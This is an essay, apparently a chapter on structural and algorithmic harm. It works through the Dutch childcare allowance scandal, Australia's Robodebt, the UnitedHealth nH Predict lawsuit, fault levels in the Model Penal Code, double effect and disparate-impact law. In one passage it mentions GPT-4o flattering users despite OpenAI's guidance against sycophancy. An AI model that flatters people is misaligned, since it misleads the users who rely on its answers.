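Public bodies are supposed to correct each other's mistakes, but several in the Netherlands failed to do so for years, and tens of thousands of families suffered as a result.

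The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

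The model was only one way for parents to come under suspicion. Staff also investigated whole groups as possible fraudsters, such as everyone who used a particular childminding agency. In one such case the tax authority stopped payments to more than 200 families, and the National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017.

The repayment rule ruined many of the families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's allowance. For example, a mother's childcare might cost €11,200 a year, of which the allowance covered €10,000. If she could prove that she had paid €1,000 of her €1,200 share, a proportionate rule would make her repay about €180, but the Dutch rule made her repay all €10,000. The tax authority also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence,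 so they couldn't get an affordable repayment plan.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a strict law and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry published *Blind to People and the Law* in 2024 and warned that something similar could happen again.

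Compensation has been slow. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and officials had recognised more than 40,000. Many parents who had lost more than €30,000 were still waiting for a decision on the remainder.

#### Who could have stopped it?

Removing the model would not have prevented most of the damage, although people often cite the affair as an example of what algorithms can do. Staff would still have investigated groups of parents, and the repayment rule would still have turned a missing receipt into a debt of thousands of euros. But the model affected who came under suspicion, and without it fewer of the victims might have been foreigners.

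The repayment rule fails the counterfactual test because any one of several institutions could have ended it. Parliament could have amended the law, and the tax authority could have argued for a milder interpretation. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, adopted a milder interpretation in October 2019 without any change in the law, and later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict one for too long. In 2017, an official had warned in an internal memo that the tax authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act.

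The Dutch case is almost the opposite of Sandy's. No landlord could have solved the housing shortage, but any of several Dutch institutions could have stopped the worst of the harm. Each could also shift the blame to another. Officials said they were applying the law, and judges said the law left them no choice. "Structural" fairly describes how blame became hard to assign, but it doesn't mean that nobody could have acted.

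### Shift schedules and gunshot detectors

Integration harm can look structural because nothing has malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm. But often a single deployer could prevent it.

Starbucks used a scheduling system that predicted how busy each shop would be and assigned shifts to match. According to Hoffmann, employees often got their schedules at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. This made it hard to plan childcare or know whether they could pay the rent. Even if the predictions were accurate, matching shifts closely to demand moves the uncertainty from the company to its staff, who lose pay when the company cuts their hours on days it expects to be quiet.

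Starbucks could have configured the system to set schedules two weeks ahead or guarantee a minimum number of hours, though some afternoons would have been overstaffed. The harm therefore fails the counterfactual test. It might pass the replacement test if rival chains were saving so much on wages that no company could afford to be more generous, but a large, profitable chain would need to show this.

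Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 2016. An evaluation that Hoffmann cites found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the number before. Officers then took longer to respond to 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. If each dispatch occupies two officers for half an hour, 70 dispatches take 70 officer-hours a day. The slower response harmed people who called 911, such as a woman whose house was being broken into, even if she lived nowhere near a microphone.

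A more accurate detector would not necessarily have helped her, because officers sent to real gunshots could not have answered her call either. The detector may also have led police to wounded people whom nobody had reported, and any fair judgement of the system has to count them. But the city was deciding how to use a limited number of officers, and it could have hired more, sent them only to some alerts, or done without the system. It stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024.

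### Does "structural" let people off?

If the word covers Sandy's landlords, petrol stations and a Dutch court, it may cover too much to be useful. Later work has tried to make it more precise. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three kinds:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Existing pressures lead people to use AI in harmful ways, as when competition pushes a company to release a system before testing it properly.
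- **Antecedent AI system causes.** The technology changes the conditions in which people act. Kilian's main example is the effect of social media algorithms on politics.
- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Each side's response makes the other's worse, as in a race between countries to build military AI.

Kilian traces all of them to trust, power and incentives, which can operate at any level from an individual to the whole world. This helps identify different remedies for the cases above. The two hiring firms face a bad incentive, so a regulator could try to change that incentive. The pricing programs form a feedback loop, since each one's price is the other's input, and a change to either program might break the loop. The Dutch courts and officials had plenty of power but trusted each other too much. Kilian says less about this problem because he is mainly worried about distrust between rivals.

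The category can still grow under this scheme. Kilian writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and admits that sorting them by what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. He also treats some disputed causes as established, writing for example that social media algorithms have increased far-right extremism, although the evidence that ranked feeds have lasting political effects is weak.

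Such a broad category is tolerable if "structural" is only a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe intended, but it is more dangerous as a judgement about blame. A minister can blame the system to avoid naming the people responsible. The replacement test makes this worse because, under it, nobody is at fault for doing what others would have done under the same pressure, and Uber's engineers could use it to excuse switching off the brake.

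Young argues that people who help to produce a structural injustice by taking part in ordinary social processes share responsibility for it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and they can meet it only by working with others to change those processes. It doesn't imply that they are guilty of anything. She distinguishes it from liability, which is backward-looking and falls on the person whose wrongful act caused a harm. Liability still applies when there is such a person, so the tax officials who broke the law can't escape it by blaming the structure.

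Young says that each person's share of responsibility depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. In the hiring case, the companies that make the models and the largest employers have the most power. Rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change, but they rarely know each other and can't see how the models work. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators should use standard audits to measure how similar different firms' biases are, since no single firm can see this. New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has checked whether different firms' systems reject the same people.

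The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought that this was still too lenient. If someone has a responsibility to help change an unjust process and does nothing for years, at some point she has failed in that responsibility, and it seems reasonable to blame her. A personnel manager who buys the same screening model as everyone else may have done nothing wrong on the day she buys it. But if she then reads that such models tend to reject the same older applicants, and never asks her supplier about it, she can no longer excuse herself by saying that the problem is structural.

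## Intended, foreseen and foreseeable harm

The personnel manager who never asks her supplier about older applicants doesn't want them to stay out of work. She is still more to blame than a colleague who has never heard of the problem, and less to blame than one who buys the model because it keeps older people out. In an incident database with only the labels "intentional" and "unintentional", her case would be labelled "unintentional", as would that of the colleague who knew nothing.

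### Four levels of fault

The Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have partly copied, divides fault more finely, into four levels. The table applies them to four imaginary managers of the county's fraud screen, each of whom stops the honest widow's housing support after the screen flags her.

| Level | The Code's test for causing a result | The county manager |
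|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | Wants honest claimants to lose their money, so that they give up and leave the county |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | Has seen figures showing that most flagged households are honest, and stops all their payments anyway |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Hears from an inspector that the screen may be flagging many honest people, thinks he could be right, and carries on without checking |
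| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Never wonders whether the screen makes mistakes, although any careful manager would |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A manager meets none of the four levels if they test the screen, find that it is rarely wrong and keep paying people until an inspector has read their files, even if a mistake still occurs.

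Wrongly stopping a benefit is not usually a crime, so the Code is useful here only for ranking levels of fault. Where a criminal statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness. Negligence is more often a ground for compensation than for punishment.

This again rewards managers who never measure their errors, since they can say they were only negligent. The Code partly addresses this by treating a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. A manager who suspects what an audit contains and leaves it unread may therefore count as knowing, but one who is too incurious to suspect anything does not.

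The knowledge test is also harder to apply than it looks, because a small risk repeated many times becomes a near certainty. If each flag has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a manager who acts on 100 flags has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>) of acting on at least one that is wrong. Read literally, the test implies that every car manufacturer and everyone who runs a large, imperfect system knowingly causes harm.

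The legal scholar Kenneth Simons argues that acting in the knowledge that somebody will be hurt is usually less culpable than acting in the knowledge that a particular person will be. This seems right for carmakers that have taken reasonable precautions. It is a weaker defence for the county, which could have protected the widow cheaply by paying her while it checked.

### Means and side effects

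Philosophers also distinguish harm that someone uses as a means from harm that she merely foresees. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The usual example is a pair of bomber pilots, one of whom kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, while the other destroys a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill as many civilians next door.

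A common way to tell intended harm from foreseen harm is to ask whether the plan would still work if the victims somehow escaped. The pilot who bombs the factory would be glad if the neighbours turned out to be away, but the terror bomber would have failed, because that plan depended on harming civilians.

The widow's loss is a side effect, because the county would have caught just as many cheats if her payment had continued. But the finance director might notice that honest people who lose their money often move away, and keep the screen because their leaving balances his budget. He would then need people like her to lose their money, even though the software, the letter and the unpaid rent would be the same.

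The doctrine of double effect excuses an unintended harm only if the good pursued is important enough to justify it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that a soldier must also try to reduce the harm to bystanders, even at some risk to himself. A county that stops payments first and checks later, to save its inspectors trouble, fails Walzer's condition.

It can also be hard to tell whether a harm was a means or a side effect. HMRC could claim that it stopped Child Benefit only to make parents get in touch, and that their loss of money was a side effect. The terror bomber could similarly claim that he needs the civilians only to appear dead until the war is over. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. HMRC's excuse looks weak because the pressure on parents came from losing the money.

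Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, doubt that a person's intentions determine whether an act is permissible. They think intentions matter mainly for judging the person. On this view, the county must stop doing this to the widow whatever its director intends, but his motives affect what we should think of him and whether to trust him with the next system. The Model Penal Code also gives the distinction less weight than double effect does, since it classes both purposeful and knowing killings as murder.

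### Robodebt

The distinction between intended, foreseen and foreseeable harm matters more when an organisation has left records of what its officials knew, as happened with Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, proposed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It covered payments as far back as the financial year 2010–11, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

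#### How averaging creates a debt

DHS compared the income people had reported to it with tax office records. Australians reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's totals covered much longer periods. If the figures differed, DHS asked the person to explain. If it didn't get payslips or similar evidence, it divided the tax office total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

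Suppose a woman packs fruit from July to December for A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. From January to June she earns nothing and lives on benefits. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, reaching zero at earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight. She receives A$500 for 13 fortnights, or A$6,500, and is entitled to all of it.

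Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. On A$1,000 a fortnight she would not have been entitled to benefits, so the department bills her for the whole A$6,500.

More generally, let *C* be the fortnights in which someone claimed, *P<sub>t</sub>* the benefit paid in fortnight *t*, *y<sub>t</sub>* her income then, *ȳ* her average income over the year, and *B(y)* the benefit due to a person with income *y*. Then:

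$$\text{true debt} = \sum_{t \in C} \left[P_t - B(y_t)\right] \qquad \text{averaged debt} = \sum_{t \in C} \left[P_t - B(\bar{y})\right]$$

Averaged income matches actual income if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. The two differ when income varies, which is common among people who need benefits for part of a year. Most people claim when they are earning least, so averaging usually overstates their income for the fortnights when they were claiming.

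Averaging can overcharge even someone who deliberately hides income. If the fruit packer had hidden her job and claimed A$500 a fortnight all year, she would owe A$6,500 for the 13 fortnights in which she worked, but averaging would double the bill to A$13,000. The real benefit rules were more complicated, and the error could occasionally favour the claimant.

The fruit packer could disprove the debt by finding her payslips, which might be five years old and from an employer that had since closed. DHS had legal powers to ask employers for payroll records, but using them took staff time. Under Robodebt, DHS saved that time by leaving the people it accused of owing money to find the records themselves.

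Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of about A$4,000 each, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

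#### What officials knew

In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for deciding entitlement. She had expected to find out how it became part of a government scheme. The answer involved both DHS and the department that set welfare policy, the Department of Social Services (DSS).

The account below draws mostly on InQueensland's (2023) report of the Royal Commission's findings and on the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, which covers its later investigation of six people Holmes had referred to it.

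- **2014.** DSS obtained internal legal advice that income averaging was unlawful.
- **Early 2015.** Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, knew that it was misleading and stayed silent. She knew that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, wanted the scheme, and that it would not save enough money without averaging.
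- **Late 2016.** DHS was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.
- **Early 2017.** After a public outcry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, opened an investigation. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled him. In March, an email told Annette Musolino, DHS's chief counsel, about the 2014 advice.
- **2018.** A new head of DHS raised concerns with the chief counsel about whether the scheme was lawful. A law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not, and DSS left it as a draft.
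- **November 2019.** The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

During these years, a tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging income. DHS did not appeal these decisions and kept averaging other people's incomes.

#### When did it stop being an accident?

DHS had programmed Robodebt to average people's incomes, so it was not an accident in the sense of a system behaving in an unintended way. At least some of MiDAS's false accusations, by contrast, came from a fault in importing data.

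People who call Robodebt an accident more likely mean that nobody in government realised it would bill people for money they didn't owe. That might have been true in 2015 of an ordinary official who knew only how the scheme worked, but it would not have been much of an excuse. The fruit packer's case takes five minutes to work out, and DHS dealt every day with people who had casual jobs. A department that planned to accuse hundreds of thousands of people should have tried a few examples first. Failing to do so was at least negligent, and the negligence began before the department sent its first letter.

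Someone who had also read the 2014 advice was in a worse position, though he could still have believed that the lawyers were wrong, since lawyers often disagree. Withnell's deception is some evidence that he was at least reckless by early 2015, because a person who hides a problem from colleagues evidently thinks they would object.

Withnell and Wilson purposely misled other officials, but that doesn't prove they purposely harmed the people who got the bills. The Model Penal Code requires a separate finding of fault for each part of an offence, and here the findings may differ. Withnell may have lied to get a budget measure approved and hardly thought about the fruit packer.

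Claims of ignorance became much harder to believe in early 2017, because by then claimants had complained publicly, newspapers had explained the arithmetic and the Ombudsman was asking questions. Wilson told the Royal Commission that she learnt about the averaging only in January 2017, which the commission did not accept. Even if she was right, the scheme ran for almost three more years. DHS was sending letters by the thousand, so anyone senior who understood averaging must have been practically certain that some of the debts were false. That puts the harm at the level of knowledge, even if nobody could have named the next victim.

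The hardest person to classify is a minister who relied on what his department told him. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected this finding. As stated, it describes something like negligence, and the strength of the case depends on how odd the proposal should have looked to him. A minister can't check every sum in a budget, but Morrison could have asked how previous methods had missed the debts that were supposed to produce such large savings.

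The date depends on whose fault is at issue. For the government as a whole it is 2015, because its own lawyers had already warned it by then. Choosing a later date because most officials hadn't read the warning would reward departments for showing such warnings to only a few people.

#### Were the false debts a means or a side effect?

The scheme could not have met its savings target without the false debts, which brought in more than A$750 million. Officials could say that they only wanted back money that people really owed and that the false debts were an unwelcome side effect, and some of them probably believed this. But on the Royal Commission's account, Campbell knew that the target depended on averaging.

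This makes Robodebt look more like the finance director's plan than the county's. But the test only shows that the savings relied on averaged debts. To treat the false debts as Campbell's chosen means, one would have to show that she understood how much of the money would come from people who owed nothing, and the evidence described above doesn't show this. Even on the more generous reading, the officials still had to meet Walzer's condition, and they did very little to protect honest people. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

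#### What happened to the victims and the officials

The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June. Newspapers put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of this was money the government had wrongly taken or debts it could no longer claim. Only A$112 million was compensation, which would average less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid.

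The Royal Commission's evidence of fault later helped victims get more compensation for the same wrong bills. Some went back to court, arguing that they would not have settled for so little if they had known what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Officials have faced milder consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred, saying an investigation "would not add value in the public interest", The Canberra Times reported in *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. Jones objected that the commission's head had served in the Army Reserve with Campbell. The head had delegated the decision to a deputy, but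 the commission's oversight body criticised how he had handled the conflict of interest, and an outside reviewer reopened the matter.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission began its investigation in April 2025 and published its report on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). The report found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. ACOSS (2026), the peak body for Australian welfare charities, said the findings would be "devastating" for victims.

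The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It can compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors can't use those answers against them, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. The remaining evidence was too weak to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The lack of a trial is therefore weak evidence of what the two knew. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, but they may still have been careless, since it examined only a few specific events and considered only whether those people had been corrupt.

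### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In an American lawsuit against the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, nobody has yet established what the company knew. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

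His estate and that of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023, and more patients and families joined the case in April 2024. Their complaint concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care he will need after leaving hospital. The table lists the main allegations, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises them, and the company's replies from UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

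| Allegation | UnitedHealth's reply | Finding by the court |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | Denied | None |
| Employees had to follow its estimates or risk dismissal | Denied | None |
| The company knew the denials were unreliable, because patients won over 90% of appeals | Denied; part of the allegation appears to use figures for the whole market | None |
| When a patient won an appeal, the company promptly issued another denial | Denied | None, though the judge assumed it was true when he let the case proceed |

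The 90% figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, though many people have treated it as the error rate for all denials. The newsletter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 succeeded. If those appeals were decided correctly, 180 of the denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has checked the other 99,800. The error rate for all denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. It is probably below 90%, because patients with strong cases were presumably more likely to appeal.

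The figure is better evidence about fault. A company that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to review the cases nobody appealed. If UnitedHealth saw such figures for its own denials and never reviewed those cases, that would suggest recklessness.

Two other pieces of evidence come from outside the complaint. A Senate subcommittee's staff reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase might have come from the program, or from new staff and policies that arrived with it. The newsletter also says that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If so, a doctor could have made every final decision, as the company says, and still had little freedom to disagree with the estimate.

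The company says publicly that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). If so, nH Predict might be only a planning tool, and the families' complaint would really be about the doctors.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law on Medicare overrides them. The other two are about the insurance contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. To win on these, the families have to show that UnitedHealth broke that promise, but not that anyone wanted Lokken to go without care.

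Evidence about motives may still come out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on what nH Predict was for, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how much money the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. They could show whether cutting needed care was a way to save money or an unwelcome result of bad estimates. The order does not settle whether the program made coverage decisions at all.

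By September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action. In May it had scheduled the families' request for certification for 31 December 2026 and told both sides to be ready for trial in December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). At a hearing on 1 September it extended one of the families' deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), so the trial may well be delayed.

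### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Some people would say that there is no need to wait for the documents. If a program keeps cutting off sick people's care and its owner keeps using it, then cutting off care is what it is for. They often quote Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who said that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and offered the phrase as a better starting point than people's claims about their good intentions. One can set out the reasoning like this:

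1. What the people in charge say about a system's purpose is poor evidence of its real purpose.
2. What the system reliably does is better evidence.
3. So the purpose of a system is what it does.

The first premise is often true, but it is too sweeping. People rarely announce discreditable aims, and officials who defended Robodebt talked about protecting taxpayers from overpayments. But OpenAI's written guidance against sycophancy was good evidence that it did not want GPT-4o to flatter people, because the company wrote the guidance before there was a scandal to explain away.

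The second premise depends on whether anyone in charge knows what the system does and could change it. We can infer almost nothing about what they want from a harmful side effect in its first few weeks, but we can infer much more if it persists after years of complaints.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because good evidence of a purpose is not the purpose itself. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in April 2025 in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. A cancer hospital's purpose is to cure as many patients as it can, he pointed out, but it cures only about two-thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but nobody runs them for that purpose.

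The bus example also raises the problem of which effect to call a system's purpose, since every system has many. Robodebt recovered money, employed debt collectors, frightened people and used a lot of paper. Someone who calls one of these the purpose must have a reason beyond the fact that it happened, usually a suspicion about what the people in charge wanted.

People who replied to Alexander complained that he had taken a slogan too literally. In their reading, Beer was telling managers that it is useless to keep describing a system by a goal it constantly fails to reach, and that they should look at the results before the mission statement. That is good advice, and the hospital example doesn't count against it. But it is a much weaker claim than the one people usually use the phrase to make, which is that someone wanted the harm.

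A more defensible version would say that the people in charge accept a harm if they know about it and could reasonably prevent it, just as a deployer can accept an error rate. The officials who kept Robodebt going after 2017 accepted the false debts in this sense, but the hospital's doctors don't accept their patients' deaths, because they can't prevent them. Accepting a harm still doesn't make it a purpose. To tell whether it is one, we can ask again whether the people in charge would have been disappointed if the harm had stopped. The doctors would be delighted to lose no more patients, whereas the minister responsible for Robodebt's savings would have faced a budget shortfall.

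### How people judge side effects and algorithms

Ordinary people don't seem to distinguish so carefully between accepting a harm and aiming at it when they call it intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story. In one version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

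Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both versions he foresaw the side effect and was indifferent to it. Knobe found a similar pattern with a second story, about an army officer, and other researchers have repeated the result many times.

One explanation is that people have a moral notion of intention, so a harm that someone knowingly ignores counts as intentional. Another is that they think the chairman is to blame and can say so only by answering a yes-or-no question. The second explanation would be a problem for incident databases, because coders who must choose between "intentional" and "unintentional" may also be recording how angry a case makes them.

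Knobe's result helps to explain why people say that a government "weaponised" Robodebt even if they don't think anyone wanted to hurt claimants. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023) that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, although Knobe's result would suggest that they should be furious with a company that knowingly keeps using discriminatory hiring software.

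"Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination" reports eight studies, mostly about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Some participants read that a person had made the decisions, and others that an algorithm had. Those who read about the algorithm were less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible, including legally, mainly because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. The samples included technology workers, so the result wasn't confined to people who know little about software. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced inequality.

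Participants were partly right, since a hiring formula has no malice towards women, and keeping on a prejudiced recruiter reflects on the company. But the rejected women are left without the job in either case, and the formula's lack of malice doesn't change what the company's managers knew when they bought it or what they did after the first complaint.

These were reactions to short invented stories, so they may not predict how people feel about a case they have followed for years. Robodebt caused plenty of outrage, but much of it came after journalists and the Royal Commission had identified who made the decisions. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, an organisation that wants to do something unpopular has a reason to let software do it, and the people it hurts will find it harder to make others angry on their behalf.

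## Whether the law asks about intent or effect

People may be less angry at a hiring formula than at a prejudiced recruiter. Whether the law makes the same distinction depends on where a rejected applicant lives and which law she sues under.

### One hiring filter

Suppose a delivery company uses software to screen applicants for jobs as depot managers. The developer trained it on the records of past managers. Those with unbroken employment tended to stay longer, so the software marks down anyone with a gap in their CV. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the software passes 600 of the men but only 400 of the women. Nobody at the company or the developer wanted this difference, which arises because more of the women have taken time off to look after children or parents.

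The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact under the American *four-fifths rule*. The filter would have to pass 480 women to reach 0.8.

Four federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines, but it doesn't determine whether a filter is lawful. If only ten men and ten women had applied and six men and four women had passed, the ratio would be the same. But if every applicant had a 50% chance of passing, a gap of two or more would arise about half the time. With a thousand in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the same ratio.

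### Treatment and impact in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more than another without a good enough reason, whatever the employer intended.

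One of the rejected women took three years off to care for her mother. A claim of disparate treatment would probably fail, since the filter would have marked down a man with the same gap. She would have a good case if emails showed that managers had chosen the penalty to keep mothers out.

A manager who sees the figures and keeps the filter anyway is harder to classify. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for public jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that a law is unconstitutionally discriminatory only if lawmakers passed it because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that test, knowing about the harm is not enough, even though knowledge is the second-highest of the Model Penal Code's four levels of fault.

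Disparate impact entered American law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required applicants for some jobs to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

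That finding about intent was doubtful. The company introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The leading case for judging by effects may therefore have involved intentional discrimination that nobody proved.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

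1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the gap.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

The rejected woman can point to the penalty for career breaks. The company might reply that managers with gaps in their CVs leave sooner. She could then show that a filter based on total years of experience predicts departures equally well and passes 600 men and 550 women, a ratio of 0.92.

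Finding an alternative may be easier with software than it was with Duke Power's test, because a developer can retrain a model and compare the results before anyone uses it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a health algorithm to predict illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled. But the company can't add points to every woman's score, because that would be disparate treatment of the men.

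### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Agencies had to give disparate-impact cases low priority and review those already under way.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the rejected woman can still sue, but she can expect little help from the government. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, will probably keep answering disparate-impact complaints with letters permitting people to sue, instead of pursuing the cases itself.

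The commission has also been withdrawing its guidance. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. The rescission is expected to take effect in January 2027. In November it sent another final rule, to abolish larger employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers. The text of that rule was still not public in early December, according to Duane Morris's *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). Ending the reports would make it harder for outsiders to notice a gap between groups.

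The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, issued in June 2026, goes further than the executive order by reinterpreting the three steps. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and common selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. An alternative practice would have to work just as well, taking cost into account. The delivery company would almost certainly win under this reading, because preferring people with steady work histories is rational. The opinion is the executive branch's position and doesn't bind courts.

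The retreat matters more for benefit screens than for hiring filters. A different part of the Act, Title VI, covers programmes that receive federal money, which could include the hypothetical county's housing support. Private citizens have been unable to sue under Title VI over disparate impact since 2001, so they have relied on federal agencies to act. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and several other agencies have done the same, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026).

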